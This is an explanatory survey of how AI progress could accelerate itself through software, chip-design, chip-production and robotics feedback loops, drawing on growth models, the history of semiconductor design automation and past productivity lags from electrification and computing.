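# Feedback loops between AI progress and hardware-intensive industries

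## How AI progress and hardware industries can speed each other up

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and compute comes from chips, power plants and data centres. AI systems have also begun to help engineers design chips and to help robots move. Where AI and a hardware industry improve each other, they form a feedback loop, a process whose output increases one of its own inputs. Better AI leads to better or more plentiful hardware, which leads to better AI.

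The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is an extreme case, and most feedback loops are less dramatic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, while people still did most of the designing. They think the new development may be how much of the work on the next generation could be handed to AI.

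### One turn of each loop

The shortest loop involves only software and requires no manufacturing. An AI system proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and keeps the change if it helps. The developer then trains a new model with the improved method and uses that model to develop the next change.

AI can also design better chips by taking over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Factories use the new design or process to make a stock of chips, and developers train a more capable model on them. That model is then used for further chip research.

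A third loop increases the number of chips but not their quality. Machines build and run more chip factories, the added chips train and run more AI, and the AI directs or improves more machines. If the loop were fully automated, robots would also mine and transport the raw materials.

Robots also create a feedback loop through the data they collect. A robot at work can record camera images, its movements and whether each attempt succeeded. Its maker adds these records to the training data of a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on many tasks and robots and turns camera images and instructions into movements. If the updated model handles more tasks, more customers buy robots, and the larger fleet records more data. The loop is weakest at turning records into skill, since the ten-thousandth recording of the same easy grasp probably improves a model very little.

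Robots can also make robots. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains why this matters in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Today, owners can reinvest output in machines but cannot use it to manufacture workers, and doubling only the machines yields less than double the output. Robots that could do a worker's whole job would remove that restriction, but if they could do only most of it, the remaining tasks would be a bottleneck, limiting total output however much of everything else there was.

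The last loop is financial and doesn't require AI to do any engineering. A developer sells the use of its models and spends the revenue on chips. With twice the chips, it can run about twice as many copies and, 80,000 Hours argues, earn almost twice as much, while the extra compute for training makes each copy more useful. But buyers tend to take up the most valuable uses first, and competition pushes prices down, both of which reduce what each added chip earns. The loop stops when one more chip earns less than it costs.

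### Why the software loop turns fastest

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought divide the loops that feed directly into AI into software, chip technology and chip production. They compare the loops by lag, the time between committing an input and having the product in use. They also give rough odds that each loop, once automated, would accelerate on its own, and estimate how far each could raise effective compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

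| Loop | Main lag | Odds of accelerating alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

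The software lag is shortest because a finished model can be used in research immediately. A better chip design doesn't speed up AI progress until a factory has made the chips in quantity, and a plan for more factories doesn't help until someone has built them.

Davidson and his co-authors also expect software research to be the first of the three to be fully automated, because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Hardware research is harder to automate because the work is more varied, much of the expertise belongs to specialists at other companies who pass it on from master to apprentice, and researchers must test their ideas in the physical world. They expect chip production to come last because it also needs capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that abundant AI labour would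 speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that wait on slow or expensive experiments.

Feedback loops within the three categories vary widely in how long they take. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas an advance at ASML requires building new machines and installing them in factories first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a range of seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite the program that surrounds it in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography could take decades. Ord doubts that the very fast loops can improve AI much on their own, because each improves only a small part of what makes AI better and soon runs out of improvements unless the other parts change too.

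In the table, the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. This makes sense because a loop can have long cycles and still complete each one faster than the last. The probabilities are guesses, though, and Forethought sets aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The 80 per cent for chip production comes from an argument about robots copying themselves, which no industry has yet tested.

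### When a loop accelerates

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same. Growth accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A feedback loop can produce either kind of growth, or growth that slows down.

A companion note, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), illustrates the difference with small numbers. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output and the owner reinvests a tenth of that output. Inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 per cent. If 400 units of input produce 40, growth is still 1 per cent. But if 400 produce 80, growth is 2 per cent, and if 800 then produce 320, it is 4 per cent. Growth accelerates if output more than doubles each time inputs double.

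Human population grew this way for a long time. By Forethought's rounded figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, and the population has not doubled again since 2000.

For technology, economists put the condition into an equation. Let A be the level of a technology and R the research effort that goes into it. The rate of improvement is

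dA/dt = c · A^φ · R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if old discoveries help with new ones and negative if researchers have already picked the easy ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what additional research effort achieves. At λ = 1 twice the effort gives twice the speed, and below 1 researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

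This form comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In his model, φ is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls over time. This happens because research has diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. Steady growth therefore requires an ever larger research workforce.

AI could supply one. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently AI runs on them. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can support, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^(φ+λ), and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ = 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If the sum is greater than 1, the growth rate rises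 as A rises. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get values equivalent to φ = −0.01 and λ = 1.40. The sum is 1.39, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. The λ looks too high, because Jones's theory caps it at 1, meaning that doubling the researchers should at most double the speed. With λ = 1 and the same φ, the sum is 0.99, just short of acceleration. Re-estimating with λ fixed at 1 would probably change φ too, so this is only a rough sign of how close the evidence is to the border between acceleration and slowing. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range also includes values that imply slowing.

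The equation also leaves out compute for experiments, data, tasks that resist automation and processes that simply take time, all of which Chan and colleagues list as possible brakes. It doesn't cover several industries that improve one another, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models that case.

Suppose that, in the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The infinite series 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Taken literally, this implies infinitely many doublings within four years, which is absurd. Constant 12-month doublings give four in the same time, a 16-fold increase. The two paths are similar at first, with the second doubling complete after 21 months on the accelerating path and 24 on the constant one.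 The accelerating path then completes its eighth doubling in month 44 and its twentieth just before 48 months have passed. Ord traces this sort of series to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered doublings of computer speed that take two years, then one, then half a year, so that speed becomes infinite by the end of year four.

Physical limits end such a series in two ways. First, they set a ceiling. Forethought sees room for only about a million-fold improvement in chip technology, or twenty doublings, before it nears a basic limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. Second, φ falls well before the ceiling as improvements get harder to find, and the curve becomes S-shaped.

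The other limit is on speed, and for hardware it should take effect much sooner. The twentieth doubling in the example would have to take about a day and a half, but printing a stock of chips takes many months. If no doubling can take less than three months, the series accelerates for five doublings, until about month 37, and then doubles every three months. By month 48 it has completed eight doublings and begun a ninth. Ord shows that whenever each turn of a loop takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can never reach infinity at a finite date.

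The number of robots that build robots, by contrast, grows exponentially at first. If twice as many robots build twice as many new ones and nothing else changes, the doubling time stays constant. The economists Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction for a whole economy, where machines that copy themselves would raise the growth rate and machines that also improve themselves would speed up the transformation.

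Improvement can come from production as well as laboratory research. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, describes how a product's unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, three doublings cut it roughly in half.

### What a lag does to growth

A lag slows even a loop with no diminishing returns and no ceiling. Suppose that one unit of capital (machines, factories, robots) produces new capital at a rate of *a* units a year, that the owners reinvest all of it, and that nothing wears out. If new capital starts work at once, the stock grows at the rate *a*. If it takes L years to arrive, the capital that arrives today comes from the stock of L years ago, and that stock was smaller. In a stock that grows steadily at rate g it was smaller by the factor e^(−gL), so the growth rate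 has to satisfy

g = a · e^(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth makes the old stock smaller relative to the present one, so the lag holds growth back more. Bambi (2008) analyses a full economic model with such a building delay in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, and proves that it has a single steady growth path, which the economy approaches in oscillations. A sudden change in the lag would therefore first cause booms and slumps in building.

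The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g. With a = 0.8 the equation gives:

| Lag L | Growth rate g, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

A two-year wait for new factories thus more than doubles the doubling time, although the factories themselves are exactly as productive as before.

Lags also reduce the effect of better technology. Suppose AI made capital ten times as productive, raising *a* from 0.8 to 8. Without a lag, the growth rate would rise tenfold. With a two-year lag, it would rise from 0.38 to 1.03, less than threefold. The faster a hardware industry is already growing, the more it gains from a shorter lag. At a growth rate of 1.03, doubling productivity again would raise the rate to 1.27, while cutting the lag to one year would raise it to 1.61.

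## Computers that helped design better computers

The semiconductor industry has used computers to design better computers since the 1960s, which is the closest precedent for AI that improves its own hardware. Growth was fast for half a century but never became runaway growth.

### From drawing boards to design software

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, or tiny switches, joined by metal wiring. Manufacturers build it in layers, printing each layer's pattern onto the silicon by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. At first, people drew these patterns by hand. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor Artifacts in the Silicon Engine Exhibit* (2009) includes one that Lionel Kattner drew in 1960 for a Fairchild circuit that could store a single bit. According to the museum, one or two engineers with slide rules could design such a circuit.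 A layout worker then made the masks on plastic sheets, which someone had to check methodically before glass plates were made from them.

Design work grew at least as fast as the number of transistors. In January 1979 Bill Lattin of Intel expected chips with well over 100,000 transistors by 1982. In *VLSI Design Methodology*, Lattin (1979) estimated that designing a 100,000-transistor chip with the methods of the day would take 60 man-years, or about 1,700 transistors per person per year. At that pace Intel's Pentium II of 1997, which had 7.5 million transistors, would have taken about 4,500 man-years. Lattin warned that without new design methods the industry would leave much of its manufacturing ability unused.

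Software had already begun to take over parts of the job. By 1966 James Koford and his colleagues at IBM could enter a circuit design on a graphical display, have a computer check it for errors and convert it automatically into mask patterns, as the Computer History Museum's *1966* recounts. Koford then moved to Fairchild and helped adapt the process to chips. Over the next two decades, three kinds of program became central to chip design:

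- **Circuit simulation** calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit, so engineers can find faults before they pay for manufacturing. The best-known simulator, SPICE, came from the University of California, Berkeley.
- **Placement and routing** programs decide where each component goes and find paths for the wires between them.
- **Logic synthesis** starts from a written description of what the circuit should do, much like a computer program, and works out a network of logic gates that does it. Cadence and Synopsys sold such programs from the 1980s.

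Intel adopted synthesis early, with a Berkeley group as its partner, because the number of transistors on its processors was growing about fourfold per generation, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016).

The price of computing determined how fast this feedback loop could develop. In 1967 Fairchild began to sell gate arrays, chips with a standard grid of transistors that needed only custom wiring, and used software to help design the wiring. Gate arrays used silicon less efficiently than handcrafted chips, but a customer could have a prototype in days instead of months. Yet Fairchild and other early suppliers gave up on automated custom chips in the early 1970s, largely because computer time cost too much, according to the Computer History Museum's *1967*. VLSI Technology, founded in 1979, and LSI Logic, founded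 in 1981, profited from the same ideas because cheaper computers had made it affordable to design chips by computer.

Chip design still required many engineers after design software came into use. *Designing High Performance CMOS Microprocessors Using Full Custom Techniques*, by Grundmann, Dobberpuhl and colleagues, describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation used largely custom methods for the fastest processors in the 1990s, with software in support. The military-electronics association AFCEA reported that chips of the Pentium II's size took hundreds of people to design. Each designer handled far more transistors than in 1960, but the number of transistors per chip had grown even faster.

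### Computers in the factory

Computers also took over control of manufacturing. From the 1970s, electron-beam machines could write masks directly from a design file. Late in that decade chipmakers adopted the stepper, a machine that projects the mask's image onto one small area of a silicon wafer, moves the wafer and repeats. A computer uses laser measurements to control the movement, because each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. Computers also schedule the factory's hundreds of processing steps and adjust machines between batches when measurements drift.

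By the early 2000s, the smallest features on a chip were narrower than the wavelength of the light used to print them. At that size, light bends around the edges of the mask and blurs the pattern. Engineers therefore compute the distortion in advance and alter the mask to offset it. Doing this for a whole chip takes an enormous amount of computation, so chipmakers came to need computers to print the next generation of chips as well as to design it.

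### Eighty years of cheaper computing

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 35 per cent a year. The prediction became known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and by the end of the 2000s advanced chips had more than a billion.

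Transistor counts are only a rough guide to how much work a computer can do for the money. The economist William Nordhaus measured performance directly, going back to calculation by hand. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by an average of 55 per cent a year, doubling about every 19 months. A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, put the total improvement since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard of comparison.

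Fast growth began around the Second World War, before chips existed and some twenty years before anyone designed them with software. The design loop therefore can't have started the trend, though it may have helped it along later. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's figures imply a tenfold improvement about every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with just over five years at the 55 per cent average. Design software and cheap mass-produced microprocessors both spread in those decades, and the series can't separate their effects.

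The date of the slowdown depends on the measure used. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip run hotter. When that stopped working, manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide among them. But the cost of computation kept falling quickly. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, and finds that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

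### Eighteen times the research effort

Steady growth took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One of them is the Charles Jones whose growth equation appeared earlier. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the calculation:

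research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

The calculation assumes a constant growth rate of 35 per cent a year, so the result depends entirely on the number of effective researchers. That number is the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the average earnings of American men with degrees. It isn't a headcount, because the spending also covers laboratory equipment and materials. In Clancy's example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million when a scientist earns $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000.

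Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues find an 8-fold increase in researchers when they scale each firm's research by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and a 26-fold increase when they use a broader count. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since it did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

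The most detailed criticism is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They first halve the 8-fold increase to 4-fold, assuming that much semiconductor research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the best people have left for software, so that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and has a quarter as many ideas, which eliminates the increase. Finally, they assume that older and more bureaucratic firms waste half their researchers' efforts, which results in a decrease.

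The result depends mostly on the assumption about talent, which is a guess. Dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less able researchers if firms pay them less, although Guzey and his co-authors answer that pay differs less than ability does. They present the exercise as a robustness test and think it implausible that the research needed per doubling stayed constant. It seems to have increased somewhere between a few-fold and 26-fold.

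They also dispute the definition of an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly objects that doubling density from 32 million times its 1970 level is a far larger step than the first doubling was. This is a good objection to the claim that ideas in general are running out, but it matters less for a feedback loop, which depends on how much effort the next doubling takes.

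Clancy also reports Henry Kressel's objection that transistor density is too narrow a measure of progress, since much research has gone into other goals such as energy efficiency. Another objection is that patents per research dollar have not fallen since 1977 across American firms in general, according to work by Teresa Fort and colleagues described in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. Neither objection shows that the next doubling of density became cheaper.

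### Why growth stayed steady

Chip research became harder so quickly because the industry was advancing so quickly. Diminishing returns are only part of the explanation, because they were unusually mild in chips. Bloom and his co-authors measure them with β, the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1 per cent improvement in the technology. For chip density β is 7/35, or 0.2, the lowest in any field for which they report it, compared with more than 3 for the American economy as a whole.

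In the growth equation introduced earlier, a β of 0.2 is the same as φ = 0.8 with λ = 1. Their sum, 1.8, is far above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, but that threshold applies only if research effort R rises in proportion to the technology A. In chips, it did not. If density doubled every two years, it increased about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort increased 18-fold, roughly the fifth root of the increase in density. If R grows as A^0.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.8 + 0.2 − 1), which is constant.

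The exact match is built in, since β is calculated from the same two growth rates. But the calculation does show that the loop was weak at turning better chips into more researchers, whose number grew far more slowly than chips improved. Better chips made each researcher more productive through design software, and they brought in revenue that firms used to hire more people. Measured research productivity fell even though it already includes any help from the software.

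This makes human labour the most important limit. Suppose that software does nine tenths of a design job instantly. The job still takes a tenth of the original time, and making computers a thousand times faster would not shorten it until software could do some of the remaining work. Design software took over such work one task at a time. The industry used the time it saved to attempt larger chips, and Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* notes that each step in automation solved one problem while creating more complexity. As a result, designers kept pace with the factories.

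AI that could do all of the design work, which today's tools cannot, would remove this brake. Each later doubling of computing power would then add designers as well as speed up their tools. If AI also did all the research behind density, and φ stayed at 0.8, each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the one before. This probably overstates the acceleration. The 0.8 includes the past contribution of design software, so the underlying value is lower, and part of the measured research effort is equipment and test wafers, which AI can't replace by thinking. AI would also face diminishing returns, because the problem is hard no matter who works on it, and it could overcome them only by supplying more effort.

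Design also contributed less to Moore's law than manufacturing did. Denser chips came mainly from better printing machines, materials and processes, which engineers develop by running experiments in real factories. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading factory cost some millions of dollars around 1970 and more than ten billion by the late 2010s. Over the same decades, the number of companies making the most advanced chips shrank to three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Density doubled faster than factory costs, so transistors kept getting cheaper, but each new generation of chips needed a larger market to pay for it.

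AI design work would not reduce most of that cost or the months that wafers spend in processing. AI could make a given factory more productive by reducing the number of failed experiments or getting more working chips from each wafer. But it would do little to reduce the time needed to build a new factory or the need to find customers for its output.

Coordination may also have smoothed the pace of progress. From 1992 the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, later an international one, that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. A new printing machine is of little use without suitable masks, chemicals and inspection tools, so suppliers benefited from delivering on time but had little reason to deliver years early. The roadmap can't be the main cause of steady growth, though, because the trend was already decades old in 1992. Faster design would put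 pressure on such a schedule but not eliminate it, because a chipmaker that finished its next circuit in a week could still have to wait for its slowest supplier.

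## Why factories gained slowly from electricity and computers

Computers improved by about 50% a year for decades, but economy-wide productivity growth barely rose until the mid-1990s. Productivity had been similarly slow to respond to electric motors around 1900. Such delays matter for any feedback loop that runs through factories, because AI can increase the supply of chips or robots only as fast as it raises output in the plants that make them.

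### Electric motors on old shafts

In most American factories of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system: the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, one broken shaft could stop a roomful of machines, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

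Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, at first only to replace the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed. Later, in what was called group drive, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The shafts became unnecessary only with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

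The economic historian Paul David made the slow electrification of factories famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to David (1990), electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners still had working plants built for steam and water power, and it wasn't profitable to scrap them.

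Most of the savings from unit drive required a new building. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factories could be lighter and have a single storey because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Unit drive also let managers place machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

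The gains were large when they came. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. According to figures that Devine reproduces, factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital.

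Old buildings explain only part of the delay. Electricity from power companies did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917, when large power stations replaced generators at individual plants. David and Wright also point to wages, which rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices in about a decade as mass immigration from Europe ended. Employers then hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. So the forty years between the first motors and the productivity surge are a poor estimate of how long reorganisation takes by itself.

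### Solow's paradox and the revival of 1995

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the productivity paradox. American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

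Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, offered a partial answer in 1994. Computers made up only about 2 per cent of the country's capital stock, so even very rapid improvement in them could not add much to total output. Then productivity growth revived. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated how much information technology (IT) contributed:

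| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 points |

This method, called growth accounting, adds up two effects. The first is the increase in computing equipment per worker, weighted by that equipment's share of businesses' costs. The second is the rise in efficiency in the industries that make computers, chips and software. Together they explain about half of the acceleration after 1995 and somewhat more than half of the slowdown after 2004.

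In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh attributed about 59 per cent of productivity growth to IT in 1995–2000 but only about 38 per cent in 2000–2006, after the dot-com investment boom had collapsed. Productivity kept growing quickly because industries outside IT improved. Those industries may have been learning to use the IT they had bought in the 1990s, as David's account would predict. But businesses were also cutting costs after the crash, and growth accounting can't separate the two effects.

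On either reading, the revival began about 25 years after the first microprocessor and lasted less than ten years, even though computers kept improving after 2004.

### What happened inside the plants

In *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007), Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw looked for the gains in a single industry, valve making. Valves control the flow of liquids and gases, and making one involves cutting and drilling metal to a precise shape. The researchers surveyed 212 American plants, compared how long each took to make its main product in 1997 and 2002, and related the change to the plant's new equipment, such as computer-controlled machine tools.

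Plants that installed the new machines spent less time setting up jobs, running them and inspecting the results. The shorter setup had the most effect on what a plant could sell. Suppose setup takes two hours and each valve then takes ten minutes. An order for 12 valves takes four hours. If a computer-controlled machine cuts setup to 20 minutes, that order takes 42 per cent less time, but an order for 120 valves takes only 8 per cent less. The investment therefore pays off best for a plant that makes small batches to order.

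When plants in the survey bought the machines, they moved towards customised valves, required more technical and problem-solving skill of their operators, and adopted new personnel practices, such as training. A plant that bought the same machine but kept its old customers and way of working would presumably have gained less. The study can't prove this, because managers chose when to buy, and those who bought may already have been planning to change their business.

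*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues (2025), examines the use of AI in production across American manufacturing. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on tens of thousands of plants for 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, AI adoption was associated with a productivity loss of 1.33 percentage points. This comparison understates the loss because companies that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it. When the researchers corrected for this, they estimated a short-run loss of around 60 percentage points.

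The second figure is hard to accept as the loss at a typical plant. Such corrections often measure the effect on a particular group of plants, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the method. But the other changes at the plants make a real loss more plausible. Adopters had more half-finished goods waiting between production steps, bought more industrial robots and shed workers, as one would expect of plants rearranging their production.

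Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance against production targets. Among plants that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than the others, but this comparison leaves out the plants that failed. The data cover specialised industrial AI, include the pandemic years, and end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. General-purpose models might be easier or harder to adopt.

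### The productivity J-curve

Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve because a graph of productivity dips before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that a technology with many uses requires large investments that accounts mostly leave out, such as new procedures, training and redesigned products.

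A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make 100 units a month. It installs a new system, and ten workers stop production work to redesign procedures and train the others. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The new procedures and training are valuable, but the statistics don't include them as output. When the ten workers return to production, the factory makes 110 units a month with the same staff. Measured productivity is now 22 per cent above its low point. The whole rise is recorded as a gain in efficiency, although part of it is the return on the earlier work.

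Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that correcting for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the measured level of American total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent. They use share prices to infer how much hidden investment accompanies each dollar of visible investment, but share prices also reflect market power and investors' moods.

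The dip at the start of a J-curve in the statistics is therefore not in itself evidence that gains will follow. The factory may be building up know-how as planned, or it may be losing output to mistakes. For a hardware feedback loop, the difference matters little at first, since a chip plant that diverts its engineers to reorganisation ships fewer chips in either case. It matters later, because only the know-how goes on to raise output.

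### When the slowest tasks limit output

Even a factory that has reorganised successfully can gain little from a machine that does only some of the work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production consists of many tasks, which machines take over one by one. The remaining tasks are bottlenecks unless machines eventually do everything. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and try to measure their effect.

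The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, firms use tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite.

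The arithmetic is easy at σ = 0.5. Divide all tasks into two groups with weights w₁ and w₂, their shares of total cost, which add up to 1. If y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each group relative to today, total output Y relative to today is given by

1/Y = w₁/y₁ + w₂/y₂

If the first group has a weight of 5 per cent and becomes infinitely productive, its term disappears, leaving 1/Y = 0.95, and output rises by only 5.3 per cent. With a weight of 50 per cent, 1/Y = 0.5 and output doubles. A tenfold improvement in the 5 per cent group is enough to achieve most of the possible gain, raising output by 4.7 per cent.

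For other elasticities, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − w₁))^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Weight of tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that intellectual work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up roughly a third of the American economy. With the value they use, σ = 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth, but with σ = 0.75 output would more than triple.

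Their evidence for a low σ comes mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which find elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, these estimates are an upper limit on σ, because firms can also replace workers by automating further tasks. They also look at computers' share of national income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of income on it while using vastly more, as one would expect if it substitutes poorly for other things.

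The calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, so it leaves out the important gains from moving the people and machines that used to do the automated work to other tasks. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, output at σ = 0.5 would rise by 10.8 per cent in the first example and fourfold in the second. Real gains would fall somewhere between those with no movement and those with full movement, since a programmer, for example, needs time to retrain as an electrician.

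### Past automation and two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. They asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and rate how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

They find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch brings no gain until the machine improves further. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines on the old ones, the economy would have missed at least 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

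These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the gap between machines and people would shrink from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts and talks. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds up research as well as production. This creates a feedback loop in which more automation leads to more ideas, and new ideas make it possible to automate more tasks. In the first of their two simulations, machines improve as they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

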